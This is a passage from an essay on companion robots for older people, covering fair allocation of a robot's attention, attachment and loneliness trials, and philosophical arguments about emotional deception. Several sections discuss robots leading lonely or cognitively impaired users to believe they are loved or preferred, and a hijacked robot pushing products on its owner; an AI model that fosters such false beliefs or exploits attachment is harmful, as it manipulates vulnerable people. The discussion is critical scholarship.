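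Rob Sparrow, one of the philosophers who called companion robots deceptive, likewise holds that people in care need recognition as unique individuals and respect as members of the human community. Jennifer Parks, whom Coghlan quotes, goes further, describing a need "to be considered unique and special by another", which she thinks a machine can meet only through deception. But "unique" and "special" can mean different things. A carer can see all twelve of her residents as unique, but she can't see them all as special if that means mattering more to her than the others do.

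An attentive carer meets the first need and leaves the second to family and friends. This is fair to a resident whose daughter visits on Sundays, but much harder on someone who has outlived everyone who put her first. She doesn't have a right to be her nurse's favourite, but she lacks something important that even the best impartial care won't provide. People like her have the most to gain from a companion robot that seems to prefer them, and may also be the most hurt to learn how it chooses whom to prefer.

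Attentiveness also takes time. Finding out why Mr Hall fears closed doors may take several unhurried conversations, and a carer with fifteen minutes per resident will probably learn most about the people who talk easily. So even a carer with no favourites can care better for some residents than for others. A talking robot that collects such facts from every resident and, with their permission, passes them on to staff could make human care more attentive without caring about anyone itself.

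### Can a robot express care that it doesn't have?

Coghlan distinguishes three kinds of care. Functional care consists of tasks such as lifting and washing. Affective care tries to change how someone feels, for instance by making them less anxious. Humanistic care is a form of affective care in which the carer shows that she understands the other person's suffering as a fellow human being, vulnerable and mortal like them. It can include a sense that the person is profoundly valuable and unique. Coghlan takes the idea partly from the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who wanted doctors to see a patient as a fellow traveller as well as a body in need of repair.

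To show what is lost without such care, he gives the example of a nurse who treated people dying of Ebola. She wore so much protective equipment that she sometimes felt trapped inside the body of a robot. Patients could not see her face and she could touch them only with gloves, which made it very hard to connect with them.

Coghlan assumes that robots will not become conscious in the foreseeable future. In his view, a robot can't provide humanistic care because it has no experience of suffering to share. He thinks a dog can't provide it either, however much it comforts people. But he argues that a robot could *express* humanistic care, and that a person might take comfort in that.

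He imagines a robot with very humanlike arms, hands and face that notices when someone is in despair and embraces them. The comfort would come from what the embrace means and not just from its pressure, which an inflatable jacket can provide. The person could understand that meaning while knowing that the robot felt nothing. Other people must also be able to recognise the embrace as an expression of compassion. Someone might imagine that a hospital pillow was hugging him back, but that meaning would be private to him.

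A song about grief can similarly console a listener whom the singer has never met. The song expresses an understanding of loss in general, and the listener applies it to her own. A robot's embrace might express "people suffer, and you are not the only one" in the same way. It can't so easily express "you matter to me more than others do", because that is a claim about the robot and the person it is embracing, and it would be false. Coghlan's account therefore works better for solidarity than for preference.

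It also requires robots that look and move much more like people than Paro or LOVOT do. Coghlan accepts that some people would find such robots creepy or comical, and that others would want only a living person. He doesn't argue that anyone should build them. Von Maur fears that pretended care could remind lonely people that nobody cares about them, and this concern would apply especially to the robots Coghlan describes.

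Not everyone thinks care should be measured against a human standard. Amelia DeFalco, a critic whom Coghlan discusses, points out that people who use Paro, a robotic seal, can give care as well as receive it. This may be a relief for a resident who spends all day being helped. Coghlan replies that patients still say they want human compassion. In one review he cites, patients and their families consistently ranked compassion among their greatest needs in healthcare, though professional carers often failed to provide it. That finding supports the value of compassionate staff, but it is not an objection to using Paro to give someone a reason to feel useful.

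In *How to Feel about Emotionalized Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), the philosopher Eva Weber-Guskar argues that a lack of mutuality doesn't rule out a good emotional relationship with a machine. This seems right if the relationship doesn't have to be a friendship. A woman who strokes Paro every evening may enjoy its warmth, calm down and look forward to the next day. These benefits are real even though the seal gets nothing from her. The relationship becomes worse if she turns down visitors to stay with it, or if she needs it to love her back. The second danger is greater if the robot's design suggests that it loves her.

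### One robot and twelve residents

Suppose a care home has one LOVOT-like robot for twelve residents, and the robot can provide 120 minutes of company a day. Ruth loves it and pets it the most. Edith and Walter have no visitors and rarely touch it, because Edith is shy and Walter can't easily bend down. The other nine pet it now and then. The home could divide the robot's time in three ways.

**Following whoever pets it most.** Imagine that the robot divides its time in proportion to each person's contact score, and that Ruth provides 40% of the petting in the first week while the other nine share the rest equally. Ruth then gets 48 minutes a day, the nine get 8 minutes each, and Edith and Walter get none. If all the time the robot spends with people counts as contact, the shares never change, because every score grows or shrinks by the same factor:

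*new score = 0.9 × old score + 120 × (old score ÷ total of all scores)*

Someone who starts at zero therefore stays at zero. A robot that always went to the person with the highest score would divide its time even less equally, because it would spend all 120 minutes with Ruth for as long as she was willing.

Giving every resident 10 minutes with the robot is easy to explain and hard to call unfair. But some residents won't want a robot in their lap, and those who have company all afternoon get as much time with it as those who have none.

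**Priority to the loneliest.** The home might give Edith and Walter 30 minutes each and divide the remaining hour among the other ten.

| Minutes a day | Ruth | Edith and Walter | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the petting | 48 | 0 each | 8 |
| Equal time | 10 | 10 each | 10 |
| Priority to the loneliest | 6 | 30 each | 6 |

The first rule is the closest to how Kiwi reportedly behaves. It sends the robot to people who clearly enjoy it, and it lets Ruth feel chosen. But it rewards people for being mobile and outgoing, and residents who watch the robot roll past them may become jealous. A nurse's favouritism at least involves a relationship that matters to both people. The robot gains nothing from preferring Ruth, so there is no benefit to the robot to weigh against Edith's loss.

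Giving priority to the loneliest residents sends the robot to the people who need it most, if somebody can identify them. Staff could ask residents, but some would be too proud to admit they were lonely. Sensors could measure how long each person spends alone, but this would be intrusive and would count people who like solitude as lonely. The rule could also embarrass Walter, because everyone in the lounge would soon work out why the robot kept coming to him. And if Edith made a friend, she would lose most of her time with the robot.

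A combination avoids some of these problems. The home could offer everyone 10 minutes and give any time people turn down to those with the least company. If four of the nine occasional users said no, the spare 40 minutes would be enough to raise Edith and Walter from 10 minutes to 30 each, without taking anything from Ruth or the five others who wanted their turn. This only helps if Edith and Walter like the robot. If they would rather have a visitor, the fair response is to find them one.

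Each rule also changes what it means when the robot comes to someone. Under the first rule, it comes to Ruth because she has petted it a lot. Under the second, it comes because it is her turn, and under the third, it comes to Walter because he is lonely. A designer could hide these reasons by having the robot greet all twelve residents as if each were its favourite. The robot could do this without tiring, and every resident might feel chosen until they talked to each other about it.

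## What happens when older people become attached to robots?

How attached residents become to a robot partly determines whether they would mind sharing its affection. Researchers write about "bonds" with robots far more often than they test for them, and most studies rely on questionnaires given after people have spent only a short time with the robot.

### Do older people become attached?

In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) looked for attachment among 14 people aged 61 to 90 who lived independently in two retirement villages. Over four weeks, each had eight sessions with Pepper, a humanoid robot that told them about the wonders of the ancient and modern world. For ten participants, Pepper simulated emotions in half the sessions. It spoke faster, in a higher voice and with larger arm movements to express happiness, and more slowly and in a lower voice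 to express sadness. The other four participants met only a neutral Pepper.

The participants rated nine statements about their attachment from one to five. Five people scored low, seven medium and two high. The researchers had expected attachment to grow, but it didn't: the two high scorers already scored high after four sessions and stayed there. Pepper's emotional behaviour made no significant difference to the overall score. People in the group that met the emotional Pepper did agree more with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper", but the researchers tested each of the nine statements separately. If those tests were independent and used the customary 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

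*1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37*

Two of the four people who said they would miss Pepper had scored low on attachment, so the questionnaire may not have captured some of what they felt. The sessions lasted five to eight minutes, so nobody spent much more than an hour with the robot in total. With so little contact, it is more surprising that two people scored high than that most did not. The study also can't show what happens when someone lives with a LOVOT for a year.

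Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, argue that questionnaires can't establish attachment at all. They propose asking four questions, based on Ainsworth's work and on research with animals:

1. Does the tie outlast the novelty, matter to the person, make them seek the robot out and distress them when they lose it?
2. Would they choose this robot over an identical one?
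3. Does this robot affect their body, for instance by reducing their stress response?
4. Do they turn to it when they are frightened or unwell, and explore more confidently when it is there?

Attachment requires a yes to the first, second and fourth questions. When Khan and Blagrove applied the procedure to published research, several studies with "bonding" in the title failed at the first question, usually because they were too short. Xu and colleagues, for example, asked people how close they felt to a robot and measured how reluctant they were to replace it, but only in a single laboratory session. Khan and Blagrove also cite a review of 30 studies of attachment to robots. Sixteen of those studies lasted less than a day, and only five lasted two months or more.

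People may be attached to a robot even if nobody has tested the bond. The best evidence on whether they see a particular robot as irreplaceable comes from owners of Sony's original AIBO. After Sony stopped supporting the robot in 2014, some owners paid an outside firm to keep their own AIBO running instead of taking a working replacement. These owners seem to have seen their robots as irreplaceable. But people who were happy to switch had no reason to visit a repair firm, so the example can't show how common such loyalty is.

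Khan and Blagrove suggest a stricter test that is possible only with robots. Researchers could copy a robot's record of its history with someone into a second, identical robot, then see which one the person chooses. In their view, someone with a selective tie would still want the original. That may be too strict. A LOVOT owner who accepts a new body containing the old memories probably thinks she is getting the same robot back, and she might be heartbroken if the company lost the memories. Under this test, she would have no tie to a particular robot, because only the original body counts as the original robot.

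### Do companion robots make people feel better?

People can benefit from a robot without being attached to it. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested whether Paro's responses add anything to the comfort of holding a soft toy. The researchers recruited 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes and randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. In nine homes, residents had Paro for 15 minutes three times a week for ten weeks. In ten others, they had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the remaining nine homes continued their usual care. A research assistant handed over the seal and then left, so that residents were not responding to a friendly visitor.

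Researchers used video to measure how long residents showed pleasure, agitation or interest. Residents looked at the working Paro more than at the switched-off one (*d* = 0.61) and talked more (*d* = 0.29). Compared with usual care, Paro increased pleasure (*d* = 0.20) and reduced agitation by a tiny amount (*d* = 0.12). Staff ratings of agitation over the previous fortnight showed no difference between the groups.

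Pleasure and agitation did not differ significantly between the working Paro and the switched-off one. Paro's movements and sounds held people's attention, but the trial doesn't show that they comforted people more than a soft toy did. The estimates were imprecise, so a modest extra benefit remains possible.

Unlike the trial, an earlier Japanese study measured residents' stress hormones after researchers placed two robotic seals in a care house. Khan and Blagrove report that residents socialised more during the first month and that their urine tests suggested less stress. The study had no control group, so the robots' novelty or the researchers' attention might explain the improvement.

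*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* compared one Paro session a week with three. The researchers assigned each of six group homes to one schedule for a month and analysed data from 85 residents with dementia. Caregivers' burden fell significantly with three sessions, by about 3.3 points on the questionnaire's scale. The residents' symptoms also improved, but not significantly. Since every home had Paro, the trial can't show how either schedule compares with no robot or a soft toy.

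The results for loneliness are more encouraging. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) summarises three randomised trials in care facilities. AIBO and Paro reduced loneliness in two of them, while Pepper made no significant difference in the third. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials, also found a benefit.

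Their own trial took place in private homes in and around Tokyo. They assigned 73 lonely people who lived alone to four weeks with BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, or to no robot, and analysed the 68 who finished. The average age was 82, and all but four were women. On a loneliness scale that runs from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it:

*extra reduction = 3.7 − 0.6 = 3.1 points*

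The true effect could plausibly be between 0.4 and 5.9 points. Murayama and Takase planned the trial around a difference of seven points, which they considered meaningful, so even the top of that range is below their target.

BOCCO emo also spoke words written by people. When a participant talked to it, a trained operator read or heard the message and composed a reply. Operators worked in shifts, so a participant might talk to several people in a week through the same robot. Relatives could send messages through it as well. The trial therefore shows that a robot can deliver human company, but not that a machine's own replies reduce loneliness.

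In a later analysis, *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, Murayama and Takase (2026) found that loneliness fell more in people who had less social contact beforehand. This would fit with the robot partly making up for missing company, but these people may also have started out lonelier, with more room to improve. Murayama and Takase call for new trials to test whether the robot helps people with little contact more.

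Other recent studies are smaller or less conclusive. *Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (2026) followed older South Koreans living alone. According to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, the 30 people who had a robot for two months became less isolated, lonely and depressed, and the study had a control group of another 30. The same review describes a LOVOT pilot in which 15 older people living alone became less lonely and happier after repeated sessions, but the pilot had no control group. Some groups of people who used Hyodol, a Korean doll-shaped robot, became slightly less lonely or depressed, but the changes were not significant.

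| Robot | People and duration | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paro | 415 with dementia, 10 weeks | Switched-off Paro and usual care | More attention than the switched-off seal, with small gains in mood over usual care |
| Paro | 85 with dementia, 1 month | Fewer sessions | Less burden on caregivers, no significant change in symptoms |
| BOCCO emo | 68 living alone, 4 weeks | No robot | Loneliness fell by 3.1 points more |
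| South Korean care robot | 60 living alone, 2 months | Control group | Less isolation, loneliness and depression |
| LOVOT | 15 living alone | Nothing | Less loneliness, cause uncertain |

Only the first of these studies compared a robot with the same robot switched off. The loneliness results could therefore come from having something new in the house, from regular contact with researchers or, with BOCCO emo, from contact with the people who communicated through it.

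### ElliQ and Jan Worrell

The figures for ElliQ are more striking and harder to interpret. According to The Indian Express, Dor Skuler, co-founder of Intuition Robotics, told investors that people in pilot programmes with health agencies in New York and Washington State interacted with ElliQ an average of 41 times a day, and that more than 90% felt less lonely.

Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of these people would have felt better anyway. In the Japanese trial, loneliness fell slightly even among people who had no robot. People who disliked ElliQ may also have returned it before anyone asked how they felt. The 41 interactions a day don't necessarily show fondness either, because ElliQ starts conversations itself. It calculates an "availability score" from 0 to 100 to estimate how likely its owner is to respond. It speaks if the score is high, but may only move or pulse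 its light if the score is a little lower. As it learns its owner's habits, it could get more replies through better timing, even if the owner likes it no more than before.

Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old widow on the coast of Washington State, received an ElliQ device in spring 2023. She has a large family, but her closest relative lives more than 100 miles away, and she sometimes went several days without seeing anyone. When a firefighter setting it up called the device "her", Worrell corrected him to "it". In the first few days, she turned down a game and a joke. Later, as she looked at her late husband's empty chair, ElliQ asked again whether she wanted to talk, and she agreed.

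Worrell knew she was dealing with a robot and talked to it anyway, apparently because the house was quiet. Nothing in this first change of attitude suggests that she had been deceived. A journalist's account of one woman can't show how often this happens, but it fits the Japanese finding about people with little social contact.

### Loss, jealousy and rejection

People who find comfort in a robot can be distressed when they lose it. The researchers who introduced 14 people to Pepper prepared for this by giving each participant a photograph of themselves with the robot, and contact details in case they wanted to see it again. None of the participants appears to have been distressed at the end.

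Stronger evidence of grief comes from companion apps. Khan and Blagrove cite surveys and analyses of users' messages after companies closed an app or changed its personality. Some users grieved as people do for a human being, and some who still had the app felt that a particular individual had gone. These studies had no control groups and did not focus on older people. Khan and Blagrove also note that a robot that stops responding is broken as well as absent, so researchers have to distinguish grief from irritation at a faulty machine.

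Companion robots often come from young companies, so there is a real risk of losing one. While Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues were interviewing older people for *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company*, the maker of Vector, a small toy-like robot discussed in the interviews, stopped producing it for financial reasons. When a service ends, the people who benefited most may be hurt most, because someone who relies on a robot to calm down each evening would lose that help as well as the companionship.

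There is little research evidence of jealousy over robots, though a resident who thinks of Kiwi as hers might resent seeing it follow Mario. Moyle and colleagues gave people Paro one at a time, and Murayama and Takase worked with people who lived alone, so neither trial could have revealed jealousy between residents. Khan and Blagrove suggest measuring it by offering to transfer a robot's history with one person to somebody else and recording whether the first person objects. Residents of the Japanese care house shared two robot seals and socialised more, which is somewhat reassuring. But that result is for the group as a whole, and a few residents could have been unhappy about sharing.

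Some people with dementia react badly to a robot. In the trial by Moyle and colleagues, residents with Paro showed slightly more anger than those with usual care in the first week (*d* = 0.20) and the fifth (*d* = 0.26). In the fifth week, they also showed more anger than residents with a switched-off Paro. By the tenth week, neither difference was significant. The residents may have got used to Paro, or the early differences may have been chance findings among many comparisons. Staff who introduce a robot should still watch how each person responds.

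*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of technology in dementia care, describes an analysis in which people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from ten weeks of Paro. The researchers advised using it only with people whose agitation was low to moderate, even though Paro is often recommended for calming agitation. But severe dementia doesn't seem to rule out a benefit. In another study in the same review, trained nurses led group activities with Paro, and residents with severe dementia maintained their quality of life and used less psychotropic medication. The nurses' involvement may explain the difference, since residents in the Australian trial were alone with the seal.

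### What do older people say they want?

Older people disagree about companion robots. Coghlan and colleagues showed short videos of the robots ElliQ, Vector and Biscuit (a furry robot dog) to 16 people aged 65 to 89 who lived alone in an Australian city. Participants worried that a robot might weaken their skills, take away some of their control or patronise them. Their opinions of particular robots differed so much that the researchers doubt one design could suit everyone, even within this fairly independent group. However, the participants had not lived with the robots, and at least two of the videos resembled advertisements.

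In an Israeli study that Coghlan and colleagues review, older people watched videos of six robots and rejected those that pretended to be friends or pets. The researchers concluded that robots for people without cognitive impairment should mainly help, entertain or provide a service, with companionship as a secondary function. But in focus groups where older people handled robotic pets, some participants could see the appeal. Those researchers suggested that people who "give in to the fiction" might find fulfilment and an emotional connection. Some people can enjoy a robot much as they enjoy a novel, even though knowing that it feels nothing puts others off.

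In interviews described in the scoping review, 17 older people in London and eight people with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka discussed a talking companion robot. They thought it could provide company, but they worried about slow replies, shallow conversation and privacy, and that it might replace human contact.

In October 2026, Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* reported on a larger study from the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The original paper has a more cautious title, "Factors influencing older adults' intention to use social chatbots", which is given in full in Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’*. The researchers invited 140 people aged 60 to 89 to talk to Ami Chat, a chatbot they had built on a large language model, and then surveyed them. People were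 more inclined to use it if they found it more authentic or felt that the conversation went both ways, and less inclined if they found it more humanlike.

These results don't quite support the headline. All the participants used the same chatbot, so the study compared their impressions of it, not a humanlike version with a mechanical one. People who already disliked the idea of talking to a machine might also have been more likely to notice its human qualities and be bothered by them. "Authentic" meant that the replies felt genuine and responsive, not that the chatbot was honest about being a machine. Ami Chat appeared on screen as a cartoon of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman. It had no body, so older people might judge a robot that asks for a hug quite differently.

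The study suggests that designers can make a companion robot responsive without making it more humanlike. LOVOT and Paro already work this way, since neither looks or talks like a person. But neither the survey nor the interviews covered whether people would like a robot to prefer them to others.

### Does it help to be a robot's favourite?

*The Influence of Robot Facial Expression and Inclusion Behavior on Rapport* (Yueh, Lin and Lin, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to this question. In it, 53 older people in Taiwan each played a game with two small humanoid robots. On each turn, a player performed an action and then chose who went next. The researchers programmed one robot to choose the participant 75% of the time and the other to do so only 25% of the time, usually choosing its fellow robot instead. For 27 participants, the robot that chose them more often smiled and the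 other scowled. For the remaining 26, the researchers swapped the expressions.

| Robot | Average rapport, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Smiling, usually chose the participant | 3.74 |
| Scowling, usually passed them over | 3.77 |
| Scowling, usually chose the participant | 3.88 |
| Smiling, usually passed them over | 4.44 |

On average, participants felt most rapport with the smiling robot that usually ignored them, and they also trusted it most. These averages conflict with Yueh and colleagues' conclusion that including people improved rapport. Participants also more often chose the robots that passed them over than the ones that included them. Several explained that they wanted everyone to have a fair turn.

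These results are not enough to conclude that robots should ignore people. Participants passed over by the smiling robot rated both of their robots higher than the other group rated theirs, but they had also been a little more favourable towards robots before the game, which might explain part of the difference. The game lasted about 12 minutes, too short for anyone to become attached. Most importantly, the rival for the robot's attention was another robot, and losing a turn to a machine probably hurts less than watching a robot pass you every afternoon to greet the woman in the next chair.

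None of these studies isolates whether a robot that shows a preference for one person does more good or harm than one that is equally friendly to everybody. Researchers could test this by giving some care homes robots that develop favourites and others identical robots that divide their attention equally. The trial would have to last for months, and it would probably need to be large. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

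*people needed per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ expected difference)²*

Murayama and Takase assumed a standard deviation of 10 points on the loneliness scale. On that assumption, a trial would need about 166 people per group to detect a difference of 3.1 points, the effect they found. The difference in loneliness would presumably be smaller between two versions of the same robot than between a robot and no robot. If it were 1.5 points, the trial would need about 711 people per group. It would need even more if researchers assigned whole care homes to each version, because residents of the same home tend to resemble one another.

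They would also have to report results for the robots' favourites and for everyone else separately. If three favourites in a home of twelve residents each became six points less lonely and the other nine each became two points lonelier, the average loneliness score would not change.

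## Is it wrong to let someone believe that a robot is fond of them?

Emotional deception means leading someone to believe, intentionally or not, that a robot has feelings it does not have. Some critics think this wrongs people even when it makes them happy. They would still object if a trial showed that being a robot's favourite made people less lonely, because they think the comfort depends on a false belief. Other critics worry more about what the belief leads people to do.

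### An illusion of being loved

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, made the best-known case against robot companions for older people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Robots cannot feel friendship, love or concern, and can at most imitate them.
2. Anyone who feels cared for by a robot is therefore mistaken about it, consciously or not.
3. Most people want to be loved, and not merely to believe that they are.
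4. A robot that makes someone feel loved therefore doesn't give them what they want.
5. Setting out to deceive people, even for their own happiness, treats them as objects to manipulate and so fails to respect them.

The third step relies on Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give you a convincing illusion of a much better life than your own. Most people would refuse to swap, which suggests that they want their lives to actually go well, not just seem to. Sparrow and Sparrow add that an illusion can leave people worse off, because they can't get what they want if they don't know their real situation. For example, a widow who thinks a robot is her friend has less reason to look for a human one.

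The second step is the weakest, because people can enjoy a robot without being mistaken about it. In the Australian trial, residents' pleasure did not differ significantly between a working and a switched-off Paro, so some of the comfort may have come from holding something soft. Sparrow and Sparrow accept in a footnote that a robot might amuse people who have no illusions about it. They compare this to an interesting view from the window, which is better than nothing but a poor substitute for human contact. That is a prediction about how much good the robot will do, not a moral objection to it, and a view can mean a great deal to someone who can't go out.

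The claim that people are deluded about robots covers unconscious reactions too, which makes it hard to test. A woman who insists that her robot is only a machine might still be deluded by this standard. But people cry at films without believing that anyone has died, so an emotional reaction doesn't prove that someone has a false belief.

Nozick's machine also replaces a whole life, while a robotic seal may take up only fifteen minutes a day. Someone could refuse to spend their life in an illusion and still welcome a brief one. The argument is much stronger when the illusion is about love. A man who found out that his wife had only pretended to love him would take little comfort in having been happy.

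### Recognition and respect

In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) imagines a nursing home run entirely by robots. It has no windows, but screens show residents some of the world's most beautiful gardens. The beds turn residents over, and a machine like a cross between an octopus and a car wash bathes them. Residents laugh and chat with their robot companions, but nobody from outside has entered the building for five years.

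Sparrow accepts for the sake of argument that these residents might be happier than they would be with overworked and sometimes rude human staff. He still thinks the home would be a terrible place, because welfare includes some goods that people can lack without noticing. One is recognition, which means having relationships with others who acknowledge you as a particular individual and a valued member of the community. Another is respect, which means others give your aims the same weight as anyone else's. An insult is a failure of recognition, and an assault is a failure of respect. He thinks only people can provide either, so a robot could at best convince residents that they had them. In his view, even someone with severe dementia is worse off without these relationships, whether or not they know it.

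Most people would say that carers wrong a resident if they mock him in a language he doesn't understand, even if he never feels hurt. This supports the idea that respect matters in itself. It doesn't show that a robot deprives anyone of respect, because a resident could have attentive carers in the morning and play with a LOVOT in the afternoon. Sparrow's argument counts against robots that replace people, which he expects to happen because care homes are short of money.

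### What the bond makes people do

Scheutz, in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, worries that others could take advantage of a one-way bond. His example is a hacker who takes over someone's robot and has it recommend products to its owner. Empathy and guilt normally discourage people from playing such tricks on each other, but a robot would most likely not feel bad about them.

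A robot's maker has similar power without any hacking. An owner who cancels a LOVOT's monthly plan loses the robot's memories, so if the price doubled, someone attached to the robot might feel that she had to pay. Dog owners face rising bills too, but they can change vets, and their dogs still remember them if they miss a payment.

This kind of exploitation doesn't require a false belief. A person can know that a robot feels nothing and still be unable to part with it, so telling people the truth would not fully protect them. Scheutz suggests designing complex robots so that they could have feelings about themselves and others. Nobody knows how to do that, and a hacker who controlled the robot could presumably switch the feelings off. Even working feelings might not prevent exploitation, since some people commit fraud despite feeling guilty. His argument is therefore a better reason to limit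 what companies can do with a bond than to prevent bonds altogether. *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that Scheutz co-wrote, also looks for ways to keep the benefits of attachment while reducing the risks.

The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe is concerned that people come to feel indebted to robots. A robot that carries out a command is only responding to it, but its owner may see the response as a favour and want to return it. Some owners of Roomba vacuum cleaners, for example, want to do something nice for a machine that works for them every day. Researchers deliberately encouraged this feeling with a care robot called Hobbit. They had older people help the robot as well as accept its help, and the participants came to believe that they and the robot supported each other.

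Van Wynsberghe fears that robots will attract money, time and gratitude that human carers deserve. Hospital staff might even give a delivery robot a "break". She prefers robots that support carers, such as exoskeletons that nurses wear for heavy lifting. She also rejects the excuse that people put on an act for one another all the time, because she doesn't think machines should be modelled on a common human failing.

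Her worry about money is reasonable, but robots would compete with carers for funds even if nobody felt anything for the robots. Her claim that gratitude to a robot leaves less for people is less clear, and she cites no measurements that show it. A sense of obligation could still do harm at home. For example, an owner who felt she owed her LOVOT its recommended daily contact might cut short a visit to her sister.

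In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue that people can be deceived even if nobody intends it. Manufacturers make baby dolls as toys, but some people with dementia take them for real babies, try to feed them and even give up their own beds so that the "baby" can sleep. Sharkey and Sharkey would therefore judge a robot by its likely effects on individuals and society, whatever its maker intended. They worry that older people might neglect human relationships, become anxious about the robot or tell it secrets without realising who else might learn them.

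They also warn that friends and relatives might visit less because they think the robot meets the person's need for company. In that case, the family's false belief causes the harm, even if the resident knows exactly what the robot is.

The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper define deception more narrowly. They consider a robot's design deceptive only if it intentionally misleads people into thinking that the robot is a real human or animal, which rarely happens. But this overlooks the belief that matters most with a companion robot, that it likes the person using it. Someone can believe this of a LOVOT while knowing that it is a machine.

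### Can a kind deception be justified?

In *Care robots and the future of ICT-mediated elderly care*, Coeckelbergh (2015) replies to "doom scenarios" in which machines do all the caring. He agrees that good care needs people, but thinks critics worry too much about deception.

He rejects the idea that robots put people in a fake world, because time spent with a robot is physical and often social, as when residents gather round Paro and talk about it. This is true, but people can be deceived in real interactions too, as in a conversation with a fraudster. The critics object that the person has a false belief about what the robot feels.

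Coeckelbergh also expects that future generations of older people, having lived with computers all their lives, won't experience robots as deceptive. They may well be harder to fool about what a robot can do, but knowing how a robot works doesn't always change how people see it. When Sherry Turkle and her colleagues showed children the machinery behind two robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the children still thought the robots could be their friends.

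Coeckelbergh's best argument starts from what carers already do. They often treat a confused person as if he could still decide everything for himself, which is an illusion, though a respectful one. Coeckelbergh thinks they should normally do this. But he thinks they may also sometimes bend the truth a little for a person's good. For example, they might give a robotic pet to someone who believes it is real, to encourage him to interact with others and perhaps have some happy moments. He argues that philosophers can't settle such cases in advance, so the people who know the person have to judge.

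Coeckelbergh would pay more attention to whether a robot draws people towards others and their surroundings or cuts them off. This test is useful because staff can observe the effect, but it can't be the only one, because a robot would pass if it got residents talking by convincing each of them that she was its favourite.

Matthias (2015), in *Robot lies in health care*, argues that a robot may deceive a patient only if the deception is in the patient's best interests, increases the patient's autonomy, causes no harm and is transparent. He thinks deception that meets these conditions is sometimes even the right thing to do. Deception can be transparent if people agree in advance to being misled, as patients in a drug trial do when they accept that their pills may be placebos.

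Another reply is that many users aren't deceived, because they know they are pretending. A reader can worry about a character in a novel without thinking the character is real. In the same way, a person may enjoy acting as if a robot were pleased to see her. If she is only pretending, she has no false belief for Sparrow and Sparrow to object to.

People differ in how far they believe a robot's affection is real. One owner treats it as a game. Another knows that the robot is a machine but can't help feeling liked, a third isn't sure, and a fourth is convinced that it loves her. The same person's view may also change over time. Sharkey and Sharkey cite evidence that lonely people are more likely to see human qualities in things. *Reconsidering Deception in Social Robotics* suggests adjusting the degree of deception with people's vulnerability in mind, because trying to eliminate deception completely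 may be pointless.

A person who pretends that a robot is fond of her has to remember that it is a machine while she treats it as a friend. If dementia makes her forget this, she is no longer pretending, so knowing pretence can't justify the deception. Sharkey and Sharkey likewise doubt that the comparison with a magic show holds for older people with cognitive limitations. Experience with computers may not help either, since even a retired robot engineer could forget how the machine works. A person could agree to the deception while she is still well, but few people have considered the question by then.

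The replies that still apply to her depend on someone else's judgement of what is good for her. They include Coeckelbergh's case for small doses of deception and Matthias's conditions about best interests and harm. This puts a lot of trust in carers, who may be tempted to think that whatever keeps a resident quiet is good for her.

### "I have feelings", "I care about you" and "I prefer you to others"

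Whether a robot gives people a false belief also depends on what its behaviour suggests to them. The table lists three messages someone might take from a robot like LOVOT, which chooses its favourites by a contact score.

| Message | Behaviour that might suggest it | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| "I have feelings" | "Breathing" quickly when a stranger picks it up | There is no good reason to think so |
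| "I care about you" | Raising its arms for a hug when she is sad | No |
| "I prefer you to others" | Passing other people to reach her | Yes, as a description of its behaviour |

None of the theories of consciousness and emotion described earlier gives good reason to think that such a simple robot feels anything, so a design that strongly suggests the robot has feelings is misleading at best.

The statement "I care about you" is plainly false, because the robot's contact score measures how a person treats it, not how she is doing. Whether she is crying or laughing has no effect on whether the robot raises its arms.

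"I prefer you to others" can be true, since the robot does choose her more often than it chooses other people. But the statement can still lead her to believe falsely that the robot chose her because of the kind of person she is, or that its preference will survive a long absence.

She could also be wrong about how strong the preference is. In the earlier worked example, each person's score settled at ten times the minutes they spent with the robot each day. If Anna spends 31 minutes a day with it and Ben spends 30, their scores settle at 310 and 300. If the robot always approaches whoever has the higher score, it will go to Anna every time she and Ben are both in the room. She will seem to be its clear favourite, even though she spends only one more minute a day with it than Ben does.

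People also mislead one another with true statements. A waiter who tells a customer "I saved you the best table" may be telling the truth, but if he saves it for whoever tips most, the customer is wrong to feel specially liked. If the waiter knowingly encourages that mistake, he is hardly more honest than if he had lied. The same is true of a designer who expects people to mistake a robot's contact score for love.

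For a robot that talks using a language model, "I care about you" may be the message closest to the truth. Such a robot may respond to signs that someone is isolated and encourage her to see other people, so the message could be partly true in the functional sense. But if the robot only stores notes about each person and doesn't rank them, "You're my favourite" would be false even as a description of its behaviour.

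### A widow who knows what the machine is

Suppose Margaret, a widow of 80 with an excellent memory, has a robot like LOVOT. Her grandson has explained how its score works. She calls it a silly thing, says good night to it and likes having something moving about the house.

Margaret has no false belief about the robot, so the argument about illusion doesn't apply to her. Sparrow and Sparrow could still say that her pleasure will be slight or short-lived, but she can judge that better than they can.

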